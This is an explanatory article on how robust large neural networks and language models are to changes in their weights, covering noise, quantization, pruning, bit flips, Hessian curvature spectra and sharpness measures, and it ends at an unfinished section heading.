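# Robustness of Large Neural Networks to Changes in Their Sensitive Parameters

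## What does it mean for a network to be robust to changes in its parameters?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. The network first turns its input, such as a sentence, into numbers. Each layer then multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, and passes the sums through simple fixed functions, until the last layer produces an output. A mid-sized language model has several billion weights. The "7B" in Llama-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, stands for seven billion.

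A network is robust to changes in its parameters if it keeps working when they change. Any change to the parameters after training is a perturbation, whatever its cause. To call a network robust or fragile, one has to specify how large the perturbation is, how it was chosen, and what counts as working. If any of these is left unspecified, two people can reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be right.

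Training starts with random weights. The network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and an error score called the loss measures how bad its predictions are. The training algorithm uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times on a very large amount of text. In large models, some weights end up affecting the predictions more than others, because nothing in this procedure makes them equally important.

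### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describe a transformer as a set of components that read from and write to one shared channel, the residual stream. For each token the stream holds a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. Each layer has two components, attention and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each of them computes an update and adds it to the stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

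h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The "h +" at the start of each line is a skip connection, which carries the old contents of the stream past the component unaltered. After the last layer, the stream is therefore the original input vector plus everything the components have added. If one component fails, the other terms of the sum are still there, although later components receive a somewhat different stream. But an extremely large number that enters the stream early also stays there, and every later layer receives it unless something cancels it.

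Attention moves information between tokens. One matrix (a rectangular table of weights) turns each token's vector into a "query", a second turns it into a "key" and a third into a "value". The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value the first token receives. A fourth matrix writes the result into the residual stream.

The MLP block works on each token separately. Its up-projection matrix expands the token's vector into a larger number of values, one per "neuron", and a fixed nonlinear function is applied to each. The down-projection matrix then shrinks the result back to the width of the stream. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) writes the output as a sum over neurons, in which neuron j contributes its activation (its value for the given input) times column j of the down-projection matrix. The entry in row i and column j of that matrix therefore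 determines how strongly neuron j affects coordinate i of the stream, and the effect becomes very large when the neuron's activation is very large. Many newer models, including Llama 3, add a third matrix that gates the neurons, but the down-projection works the same way.

### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

For a language model, the loss on a text is the average over its tokens of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and lower is better. A model that always divided its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10. Loss and perplexity rise and fall together on the same text, but perplexity grows exponentially with loss. If loss rises from 2 to 9, perplexity rises from about 7 to about 8,100, so damage that looks moderate on a graph of loss can look extreme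 on a graph of perplexity.

Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, is less closely tied to either. On many multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. As Xu (2026) points out in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, accuracy then depends only on how the options rank, while perplexity depends on the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and the best wrong option 0.2. Damage that halves both probabilities raises the loss on the right answer by 0.69 but doesn't change the model's choice. If the probabilities were instead 0.41 and 0.40, moving 0.01 from the right option to the wrong one would change the choice but barely affect the loss. Xu compressed models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and found that the correlation between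 perplexity and accuracy was 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, but only 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

Perplexity can also stay the same when the model changes, because it is an average. A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 on them, and so does a model that gives them 0.8 and 0.3125. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes this point about compressed models and recommends also comparing the old and new probability distributions directly. In *Compressing LLMs* (2023), the perplexity of the Vicuna models did not vary significantly until compression had removed about 45 to 60% of the weights, so it missed subtler changes in what the models could do. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved for a class of transformers that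 if the model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model gets wrong.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B compressed by two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both store weights in four bits. Before compression, the model had a perplexity of 7.22 on Wikipedia text and answered 62.7% of a set of numerical finance questions correctly. GPTQ gave better perplexity than AWQ (7.49 against 7.62) but fewer correct answers (57.2% against 61.0%). Someone who checked only perplexity would therefore have chosen the compressed model that was worse at the finance questions.

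A small net change in accuracy can hide many changed answers, as *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) found by counting the test items that each of a range of compressed models newly failed and newly passed. Accuracy can also hold steady and then drop suddenly. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on a coding test began at 0.88, was still 0.86 at a noise level of 0.002, fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and reached zero at 0.006. Measures based on likelihood, such as loss, change smoothly as this kind of noise grows. A flat accuracy curve is therefore decent evidence that the model can still do that test, but weak evidence that the model hasn't changed.

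### Kinds of change

Random noise is the simplest perturbation to study. The experimenter adds a small number to every weight, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, so the direction of the change is random. People rarely do this to a model in use, but it gives a baseline for comparing other perturbations.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest permitted value. Four bits allow sixteen values, usually with a separate scale for each block of weights. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly. Pruning removes weights, in practice by setting them to zero. It often removes half of them and leaves the rest unchanged.

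A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, through a hardware fault or deliberate interference. The harm depends on which bit flips. The common bfloat16 format has sixteen bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the scale) and seven for the digits. For a weight of 0.03, flipping the last digit bit changes the value by less than one percent, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to roughly 10 to the power 37.

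Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, for example to make a general model follow instructions or write better code. The new data determine the direction in which the weights change, so the change is not random and does not normally damage the model. The last kind of change is deliberately harmful. An attacker with access to the weights, or a researcher studying the worst case, searches for the smallest change that ruins the model.

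### Three different questions

People who ask whether a network is fragile may be asking any of three questions. One is what a typical change of a given size does. Drawing random perturbations and looking at the usual result answers this question. In large language models, random perturbations with small σ usually have very little effect.

Robustness can also refer to the worst-case perturbation, the change of a given size that does the most damage. Size here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Chen and colleagues used optimisation to search for such a direction in three models of seven or eight billion parameters, keeping its length equal to that of their random noise. Every capability they tested had already collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Because the search can miss the worst direction, the true worst case is at least as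 bad. Fine-tuning fell between random noise and the direction found by the search, closer to one or the other depending on the data.

Or they may be asking what happens if one particular parameter is removed. Neither of the other answers settles this. Noise with σ = 0.001 on seven billion weights has a total length of over 80, far more than the value of almost any single weight, and Chen and colleagues found that it left the scores of Qwen2.5-7B practically unchanged. Yet researchers at Apple found that deleting a single parameter in Llama-7B, a "super weight", leaves the model unable to produce meaningful text. A sensitive parameter is one like this, where a change alters the model's behaviour far more than the same change to a typical parameter would.

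A network with two weights is enough to show how all this can be true at once. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu et al., 2023) uses a neuron with the output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to explain why a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The numbers here are invented for illustration. If the inputs are x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 1, and the weights are w₁ = 0.03 and w₂ = −1, then y = 3 − 1 = 2. The network answers "yes" when y is above zero and "no" otherwise.

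| Change | w₁ | w₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | −1 | 2 | yes |
| Lower w₂ by 0.01 | 0.03 | −1.01 | 1.99 | yes |
| Lower w₁ by 0.01 | 0.02 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| Delete w₂ | 0.03 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| Delete w₁ | 0 | −1 | −1 | no |
| Round both to the nearest 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | no |
| Flip the sign bit of w₁ | −0.03 | −1 | −4 | no |
| Worst change of length 0.021 | 0.009 | −1.0002 | −0.1 | no |

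Changing w₁ by 0.01 moves the output a hundred times further than changing w₂ by 0.01, because w₁ multiplies an input a hundred times larger. Pruning by size would delete w₁ first, since it is much smaller than w₂, and the output would be wrong. Rounding to tenths has the same effect, although it leaves w₂ unchanged. Real networks can have differences this large between inputs. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that in language models above about six billion parameters, a few internal values are around 100 times larger than the typical ones.

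The last row shows how the worst case differs from the typical one. A change of length 0.021 flips the answer only if it points within about 18 degrees of the worst direction, and with two weights roughly one random direction in ten does. With more weights, that fraction falls very quickly. The part of a random change that lies along any given direction shrinks, relative to the change's total length, as one over the square root of the number of weights, or about 1 in 84,000 for seven billion weights. A network can therefore pass every test with random noise and still have a direction in which a small change would ruin it.

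In a real network, training has already brought the slope of the loss close to zero, so the harm from a small change depends largely on how the loss curves. The Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. Weights in different layers also multiply one another's effects, whereas the effects of w₁ and w₂ in this example add.

Robustness to parameter changes concerns changes to the model while the inputs stay the same. Robustness to altered inputs is a separate property. *Brittlebench* (2026), for example, measures how far scores drop when someone rewords or pads the prompts without changing the weights.

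Compressing or fine-tuning a large model changes its parameters, and a fault can change them while the model is running. Anyone working with the model needs to know beforehand which changes it can tolerate.

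## Does having many parameters make a network fragile in principle?

A simple probability argument suggests that a large network should break at the slightest disturbance. If a network works only when all n of its parameters are right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, then the network works with probability pⁿ. This probability falls as parameters are added. With p = 0.999999 and seven billion parameters, it is about e⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

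The argument fails for networks because it depends on every parameter having to be right, as every character in a password does. Training lowers the loss without comparing any weight with a correct value. The loss depends on all the weights together, and a great many combinations of weights give almost the same loss. The errors can still be independent, as the argument requires, because an experimenter who adds random noise draws each weight's error separately.

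*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) describes a 48-parameter model of how certain rat cells respond to growth factors. Earlier researchers had fitted all 48 parameters at once to 68 measurements. The fit left each parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50, yet the model made precise predictions about new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

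A theorem also directly contradicts the pⁿ rule. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) constructs networks that encode logic puzzles. A puzzle with m clauses needs at most 14m + 4 parameters, and its answer depends on whether any permitted input can push the network's output above a threshold. Adding Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.0005 to every parameter changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). This bound shrinks as the network grows, from about 0.0003 for m = 64 (up to 900 parameters) to about one in nine million for m = 128.

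This works because the gap between the network's highest output and the threshold is at least m/60, while the proof's estimate of the combined effect of all the noise averages less than m/100. Both grow in proportion to m, but chance departures from the average grow only as the square root of m. Soltanalian designed the networks so that the gap grows with their size. If it stayed constant, the accumulated noise could exceed it. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that many noisy parameters must ruin a network, but it doesn't establish whether training produces networks with such a gap.

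### How the loss responds to a small change

Let θ be the list of trained parameters, δ the list of changes to them, g the slope of the loss L at θ, and H the Hessian. For small changes,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The last term sums ½ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over every pair of parameters i, j. After training, g is close to zero, so this term determines how much the loss rises.

For random noise, each δᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². The product of two different δ's averages zero, because they are independent, and the square of any one of them averages σ². Only the diagonal entries of H survive the averaging. Their sum is called the trace, so

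average rise in loss ≈ ½ σ² × trace(H)

The slope term also averages to zero, so the formula holds even if training hasn't finished. The off-diagonal entries, which describe how pairs of weights interact, drop out here but matter for other kinds of change.

The worst case requires looking at directions instead of single parameters. Any Hessian has n perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with its own curvature, an eigenvalue λ. Moving a distance c along one of them changes the loss by ½λc², and the effects of moving along several simply add. A change of length r therefore does the most damage if it spends its whole length on the direction with the largest eigenvalue:

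worst rise in loss ≈ ½ r² × λmax

The trace is also the sum of all the eigenvalues, so the effect of random noise depends on the average curvature, while the worst-case effect depends on the largest eigenvalue.

An invented network with a million parameters has ten eigenvalues of 100 and 999,990 of 0.001, so the trace is about 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000. Noise with σ = 0.01 has a total length of about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 and raises the loss by ½ × 0.0001 × 2,000 = 0.1 on average. About 95% of random draws raise it by between 0.07 and 0.15. Along the steepest direction, a change of length √(2 × 0.1/100), or about 0.045, is enough to raise the loss by 0.1. That is about 220 times shorter than the random noise. In general, the ratio of the two lengths is √(largest eigenvalue / mean eigenvalue), which here is √(100/0.002).

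It helps to compare this network with two others of the same size whose eigenvalues are all equal.

| Eigenvalues of a million-parameter network | Rise in loss from noise with σ = 0.01 | Length of the worst change that raises loss by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.002 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ten of 100, the rest 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| All 100 | 5,000 | 0.045 |

The pⁿ argument fits a network whose eigenvalues are all 100, where every direction matters and small random errors are fatal. If every eigenvalue is instead 0.002, no direction is especially dangerous, and noise raises the loss by the same average amount as in the uneven network. The rise varies much less between draws, staying within about 0.0003 of 0.1, while in the uneven network it ranges from about 0.07 to 0.15. The average alone doesn't reveal the uneven network's ten steep directions, along which a change 220 times shorter does the same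 harm.

### A few stiff directions and many loose ones

Real networks turn out to be uneven. Sagun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed the spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) before and after training and found a large bulk near zero with a few values scattered far above it. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, explained much of this by splitting the Hessian in two. If f is the network's output on one training example and ℓ is the loss on that example, then

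H = average of ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + average of ℓ′ ∇²f

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. The part containing ℓ′ becomes small near the end of training if the remaining errors are small, or if they are unrelated to the curvature of the outputs. In what is left, each example adds curvature along a single direction, the one that changes its own output fastest. With M parameters and N examples, at least M − N directions get no curvature at all.

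A related explanation for the large eigenvalues is that examples of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so their contributions add up along a shared direction. To test this, Sagun and colleagues trained small networks to sort points drawn from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters. In each case, the number of large eigenvalues equalled the number of clusters.

The number of examples can't be the whole explanation for a language model, which usually trains on many more tokens than it has weights. Data may not fully explain the outliers either. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) analyses networks whose layers multiply together with no nonlinear functions between them. Each dominant eigenvalue is a sum with one term per layer, while each eigenvalue in the bulk has only one such term. If the terms are of similar size, the dominant eigenvalues of a 30-layer network are about 30 times larger, whatever the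 data. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, offers a broader account that also covers transformers. Near the actual network there is a more symmetric one, whose symmetry forces large groups of eigenvalues to be equal and many to be zero. Moving from the symmetric network to the actual one breaks the symmetry and splits the groups into the observed clusters and outliers. These explanations are compatible, and all lead to a few steep directions among many flat ones.

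*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) pointed out that early measurements used networks with only thousands of parameters, so it was unclear whether the pattern would hold in models with many millions. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, have since found isolated outliers in Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and a consistent spectrum in the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the same family. In a Llama 2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) found eigenvalues that fall off roughly as a power law. That calculation covered only certain combinations of weights and ignored curvature shared between layers, so it is better evidence that the spectrum is uneven than that it has any exact shape.

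Granziol and Juarev also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on Wikipedia text. It included very large negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions where moving the weights would lower the loss. The model was therefore not at a minimum for that text. Negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones in the trace, so the average response to noise can be small even when the loss curves steeply upward in some directions and downward in others. The estimate used only ten steps of an iterative method, and Granziol and Juarev call the result indicative.

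Physicists and biologists had described similar spectra in much smaller models, which they call "sloppy" models, with steep directions called stiff and flat ones sloppy. *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix* describes spectra in which each direction, counting down from the stiffest, matters less than the one before by a roughly constant factor, and the largest eigenvalue is typically more than a million times the smallest. Gutenkunst and colleagues checked 17 published models of cell signalling, metabolism, daily rhythms and other processes, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. In all but one, the eigenvalues spanned a factor of more than a million. The distance needed for a given effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so in those models one can move over a thousand times further along the sloppiest direction than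 along the stiffest for the same effect.

Unlike Sagun's classifiers, these models had no gap between important and unimportant directions, because their eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The stiff directions also usually mixed many parameters, so finding a stiff direction doesn't by itself identify a sensitive parameter. Gutenkunst and colleagues measured sensitivity to relative changes, such as doubling a reaction rate, while the noise formula above uses absolute changes, so the numbers from the two fields are not directly comparable, although the geometry is the same.

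Because of that geometry, if biologists measure every parameter separately and with equal error, the stiffest direction determines how precise the measurements must be, since independent errors always have a component along it. In the million-parameter example, just ten directions account for half the effect of random noise. Fitting all the parameters together avoids this problem because the data constrain the stiff combinations and leave the sloppy ones free. According to *Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008), mutations along stiff directions likewise change a cell's behaviour a lot, while those along sloppy directions barely change it.

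A model with several parameters isn't necessarily much more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) gives the counterexample of fitting a plane to data by linear regression. The eigenvalues for this fit are all roughly the same size, so no direction in parameter space is especially sensitive or insensitive.

### What changes when a network gets wider

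Designers usually draw a layer's initial weights with a variance proportional to 1/M, where M is the number of weighted inputs each neuron sums, so that the sum stays the same size however wide the layer is. Each term is then typically about 1/√M of the size of the sum. Deleting one typical weight changes the sum by about 10% of its usual size when M = 100, and by about 1% when M = 10,000. Deleting a weight that multiplies an unusually large input can change the sum by much more.

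Widening a network can make it more sensitive to changes along certain directions in parameter space, even as its average sensitivity across all directions falls. In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018) studied the Fisher information matrix F, for which δᵀFδ is the average squared change in a network's outputs after a small parameter change δ. With a squared-error loss, F equals the Hessian when the network fits its data perfectly. They proved that, for fully connected networks with random weights and a fixed number of outputs, the mean eigenvalue of F shrinks in proportion to 1/M as the width M grows, while the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to M. Numerical experiments with three-layer networks matched the formulas closely.

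More parameters can therefore make the typical change less harmful and the worst change more harmful, at least when the total length of the change is fixed. Networks can also be compared with something else held fixed, such as the amount of noise on each weight. Because the number of weights grows as M², the same noise on each weight adds up to a longer change in a wider network. The following table applies Karakida and colleagues' formulas to three ways of comparing networks.

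| What stays the same as width M grows | Effect of a random change | Effect of the worst change of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of the change | falls as 1/M | grows as M |
| Noise added to each weight | grows as M | grows as M³ |
| Noise relative to the typical weight | stays constant | grows as M² |

Whether wide networks are robust to random noise therefore depends on how the noise scales. Rounding error, for example, usually scales with the size of the weights, so rounding to a fixed number of bits is closer to constant relative noise than to constant absolute noise. In all three comparisons, though, the worst change gets worse relative to the random one by a factor of M².

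It is uncertain how much of this carries over to trained language models. In Karakida and colleagues' theory, if the number of outputs grows with the width M, the mean eigenvalue stops falling and the largest grows at least as M and at most as M². Language models have one output per possible token, often tens of thousands. The theory also assumes random weights, which training changes. Sagun and colleagues found that enlarging a trained network scaled the bulk of the eigenvalues but did not change the large ones, which suggests that the worst direction need not get steeper. Chen and colleagues found that larger language models keep their benchmark scores better under random noise, whereas the random-weight theory gives the opposite trend for a fixed noise per weight.

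### The smallest change that alters an output

Curvature describes the average loss over many examples. For individual outputs, Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, derived an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer's weights that turns a particular output into another.

Suppose the layer multiplies an input vector z by a weight matrix W, and later layers turn the product Wz into the network's output. Working backwards from the desired output gives the product that the layer would have to produce. Call the difference between that product and the current one d. The change in the weights, ΔW, must then satisfy ΔW z = d. Many matrices do, but any part of ΔW that acts only on directions perpendicular to z has no effect on this input and wastes length. Removing that part leaves

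ΔW = d zᵀ / |z|², which has length |d| / |z|

For several inputs at once, the formula replaces zᵀ/|z|² with the pseudoinverse of the matrix of inputs, a standard generalisation of division.

The two-weight network in the previous section had inputs of 100 and 1 and an output of 2. The length of its input vector, |z|, is about 100, so the smallest weight change that brings the output to zero has a length of about 2/100 = 0.02. Large activations therefore make a layer easy to disturb. Width has a similar effect. If each of M inputs has a typical size of 1, |z| is about √M, so the smallest change to the last layer that moves the output by a given amount shrinks as 1/√M. This is consistent with the largest eigenvalue being proportional to M.

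The formula assumes that the later layers can be run backwards near the current values, so that each nearby target output corresponds to some product the changed layer could produce. Smooth functions can satisfy this. ReLU, a common function that sets negative values to zero, satisfies it only where the values involved stay positive. A language model with more possible tokens than numbers in its residual stream can't satisfy it for any layer before the last, because the model can't produce most combinations of output scores. With several inputs, there may be no exact solution, in which case the formula gives the best approximate one. Evans and Tanner have no closed formula for changes spread over several layers, but they prove that allowing more layers to change can never make the smallest change larger.

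They tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points into four classes. For one point, the calculated minimum length of a change that would switch the class was 0.421 in layer 1 but only 0.104 in layer 4. They then trained changes to one layer at a time, penalizing length. The shortest change in layer 4 that switched the class had a length of 0.110, and no change shorter than the calculated minimum switched it.

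A second result from the same paper drops the assumption about running layers backwards and allows every weight to change, which makes its bound more cautious. Let the margin be the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one, and let K be a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how far the scores can move per unit of change in the parameters. A parameter change with a length below margin / (√2 × K) provably cannot switch the class for that input.

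Evans and Tanner replaced the later layers of Phi-2, a Microsoft language model, with a linear approximation and found that later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones. They also considered low-rank compression, which replaces a matrix with one that has fewer independent rows. The approximation gave a safe limit of about rank 1,900 for the tested inputs, down from 2,560, while the Lipschitz bound gave about 2,100. They treat the 1,900 figure as a guide to sensitivity, not a guarantee, because it comes from an approximation.

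### Where the quadratic picture fails

The expansion of the loss ignores terms beyond second order, which is reasonable only for small changes. In the million-parameter example, the formula gives a loss increase of ½ × 100 × 100 = 5,000 for a change of length 10 along the steepest direction. A model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.5. The change is therefore far too large for the formula to apply, and the 5,000 figure is not a usable estimate of the damage.

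Benchmark scores depart from the quadratic in a different way. They stay almost level as random noise grows, then collapse at the edge of what Chen and colleagues call a basin. The Hessian of the loss doesn't determine where that edge lies.

Deleting a single weight can raise the loss far more than the local slope and curvature predict. Suppose, as an invented example, that the score for a correct answer is y = 1,000w − 10, the trained weight w is 0.03, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ʸ), a common choice for yes/no questions. Then y = 20, and the loss is about two billionths. The loss is so flat around w = 0.03 that the slope and curvature together predict a rise of about one millionth if w is set to zero. But y actually falls to −10, and the loss rises to about 10. The Hessian misses this rise because it measures curvature only at the trained weight, where the network is so confident that small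 changes in w barely affect the loss. A parameter can therefore seem unimportant in every test with small noise and still be essential.

Depth can also make a network fragile, because a small change in an early layer alters the input to the next layer, which may enlarge the difference before passing it on. Over 32 layers, growth of 10% per layer would multiply the difference by about 21, and growth of 50% per layer would multiply it by more than 400,000. Random networks with large enough weights do behave like this. Theorists call them chaotic because nearly identical signals drift apart from layer to layer. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) notes that the quantities that determine the eigenvalues can grow exponentially in extremely deep networks of this type. The expansion around the trained point may still be correct there, but the region where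 it is useful becomes tiny.

Skip connections don't automatically prevent this. Karakida and colleagues point out that the corresponding quantities also diverge in extremely deep residual networks. But amplification reaches its theoretical maximum only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. When Evans and Tanner retrained a ten-layer linear network to change one answer, the changes they found were much closer in length to the Lipschitz bound than the bound's worst-case exponential dependence on depth would suggest.

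## How can sensitive parameters be found and sensitivity measured?

A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or store. Researchers therefore estimate its trace and largest eigenvalue indirectly, or they change the weights and measure the effect on the loss.

### Measures for the whole model

The noise test is the simplest. It averages the rise in loss over many draws of Gaussian noise, and each draw requires one run through a set of texts. The average shows how a typical change affects the loss at the chosen σ, even where the quadratic approximation is no longer accurate, but it gives little information about other values of σ. It also gives almost no information about the worst case, and drawing more noise doesn't help, because random directions are almost never close to the worst one.

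The basic tool for working with the Hessian H is the product Hv, which describes how the loss gradient g changes as the weights move in direction v. Software computes Hv by differentiating g·v, which avoids forming H and takes only as much compute as a few ordinary gradient computations. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) gives short procedures for obtaining the trace and top eigenvalue of H from such products.

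To estimate the trace, one sets each entry of v to +1 or −1 at random with equal probability, computes vᵀHv, and averages the results over many such v. With two weights, vᵀHv equals H₁₁ + H₂₂ + 2v₁v₂H₁₂. The last term is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages out and leaves the trace. To estimate the top eigenvalue, one starts with a random v and repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales it. Each multiplication scales the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value comes to dominate. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 50, ten rounds increase the first part relative to the second by a factor of about 1,000. If they are 100 and 99, this takes nearly 700 rounds. Because the method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, the result may be negative.

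This takes a lot of computation for language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the iteration can need hundreds of products and may fail to converge, and that fast attention code typically doesn't provide the second derivatives the iteration requires. Most studies have therefore used networks of around 10 million parameters.

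Kalra and colleagues use a cheaper substitute, critical sharpness. They take the direction Δ in which the training algorithm is about to move the weights and look for the smallest step size η at which θ − ηΔ has a higher loss than θ. Critical sharpness is 2/η. Doubling or halving η and then bisecting finds it in five or six runs of the model. If the loss is quadratic, its value along this line is

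L − η g·Δ + ½ η² ΔᵀHΔ

which climbs back to L at η = 2 g·Δ / ΔᵀHΔ. In plain gradient descent Δ equals g, so critical sharpness equals gᵀHg / gᵀg, an average of the eigenvalues weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. It can't exceed the top eigenvalue, and it is far smaller when the gradient has little component along the steepest direction. Kalra and colleagues used it on saved versions of the language model OLMo-2 7B. In small image classifiers that processed the whole dataset at each step, however, the top eigenvalue rose steadily early in training while critical sharpness hardly moved and then jumped.

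The trace and the top eigenvalue describe only very small changes. For larger ones, researchers look for the worst loss within a radius ρ:

maximum of L(θ + δ) − L(θ) over all δ no longer than ρ

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method, approximates the worst δ by taking a single step of length ρ along the gradient. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses the resulting "SAM-sharpness" as a measure. Computing it takes little more work than computing one gradient. But at a trained point the gradient is nearly zero and may not point close to the direction of steepest curvature. A search that takes many uphill steps from several starting points can therefore find a more damaging change, though it may still miss the worst one.

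*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the trace and top eigenvalue with versions computed from actual losses at a finite distance. It tested how well each, paired with a measure of the network's complexity, accounted for the gap between training and test loss across many trained networks. The distance typically mattered much more than the choice between trace and eigenvalue, and the infinitesimal versions sometimes failed where the finite ones worked. The study measured performance on new data rather than robustness to weight changes, but its result is a good reason to test a curvature figure at the size of change one cares about before trusting it.

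### The rescaling problem

Because a ReLU only sets negative values to zero, multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 therefore changes the Hessian but not the function the network computes.

A simple case is the two-weight network f(x) = w₂ ReLU(w₁x), with the loss ½(f(x) − 1)² and one training example, x = 1, whose correct output is 1. If w₁ and w₂ are positive and their product is 1, the loss is zero and its Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 1. The Hessian's trace is w₁² + w₂², which is also its top eigenvalue because the other eigenvalue is zero.

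| w₁ | w₂ | f(3) | Trace | Average rise in loss, noise with σ = 0.01 | Average rise in loss, noise of 1% of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

The fifth column is correct. Noise with σ = 0.01 ruins the last network because it is as large as w₂. But sharpness is not a property of the function, since all three networks make identical predictions while their sharpness differs by a factor of 5,000. It therefore cannot explain why one network does better than another on new data. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) attributes this objection to a 2017 paper by Laurent Dinh and colleagues. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) extends it to a broader class of symmetries and shows that the trace can grow without limit along them.

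One remedy is to multiply each entry Hᵢⱼ by the sizes of weights i and j. Cheng and colleagues do this in all their sharpness measures. In the example, every entry becomes 1 and the trace is 2 in all three rows. This matches the last column because the adjusted Hessian describes noise proportional to each weight. ASAM, a variant of SAM, makes a similar adjustment to the search radius.

Other measures define distance differently. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures the length of a weight change by its effect on the model's output probabilities, which stay the same when the weights are reparameterized. *Monge SAM* (2025) measures length along the loss surface itself, so an uphill step counts as longer than a level one. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* uses two more measures from earlier work, relative flatness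 and the Fisher–Rao norm, although the Fisher–Rao norm is invariant only for architectures that meet certain assumptions.

Transformers complicate this because, as *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes, they have symmetries other than rescaling. In the basic form of attention, only the products of queries and keys matter, so one can apply any invertible matrix to all the queries and a compensating one to all the keys without changing the result. This mixes weights together, and multiplying each Hessian entry by the sizes of two weights doesn't cancel the effect.

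An invariant measure isn't always the right one for robustness, though. The ordinary Hessian is better for noise of fixed strength on every weight, while the adjusted version is better for rounding.

### Scores for single parameters

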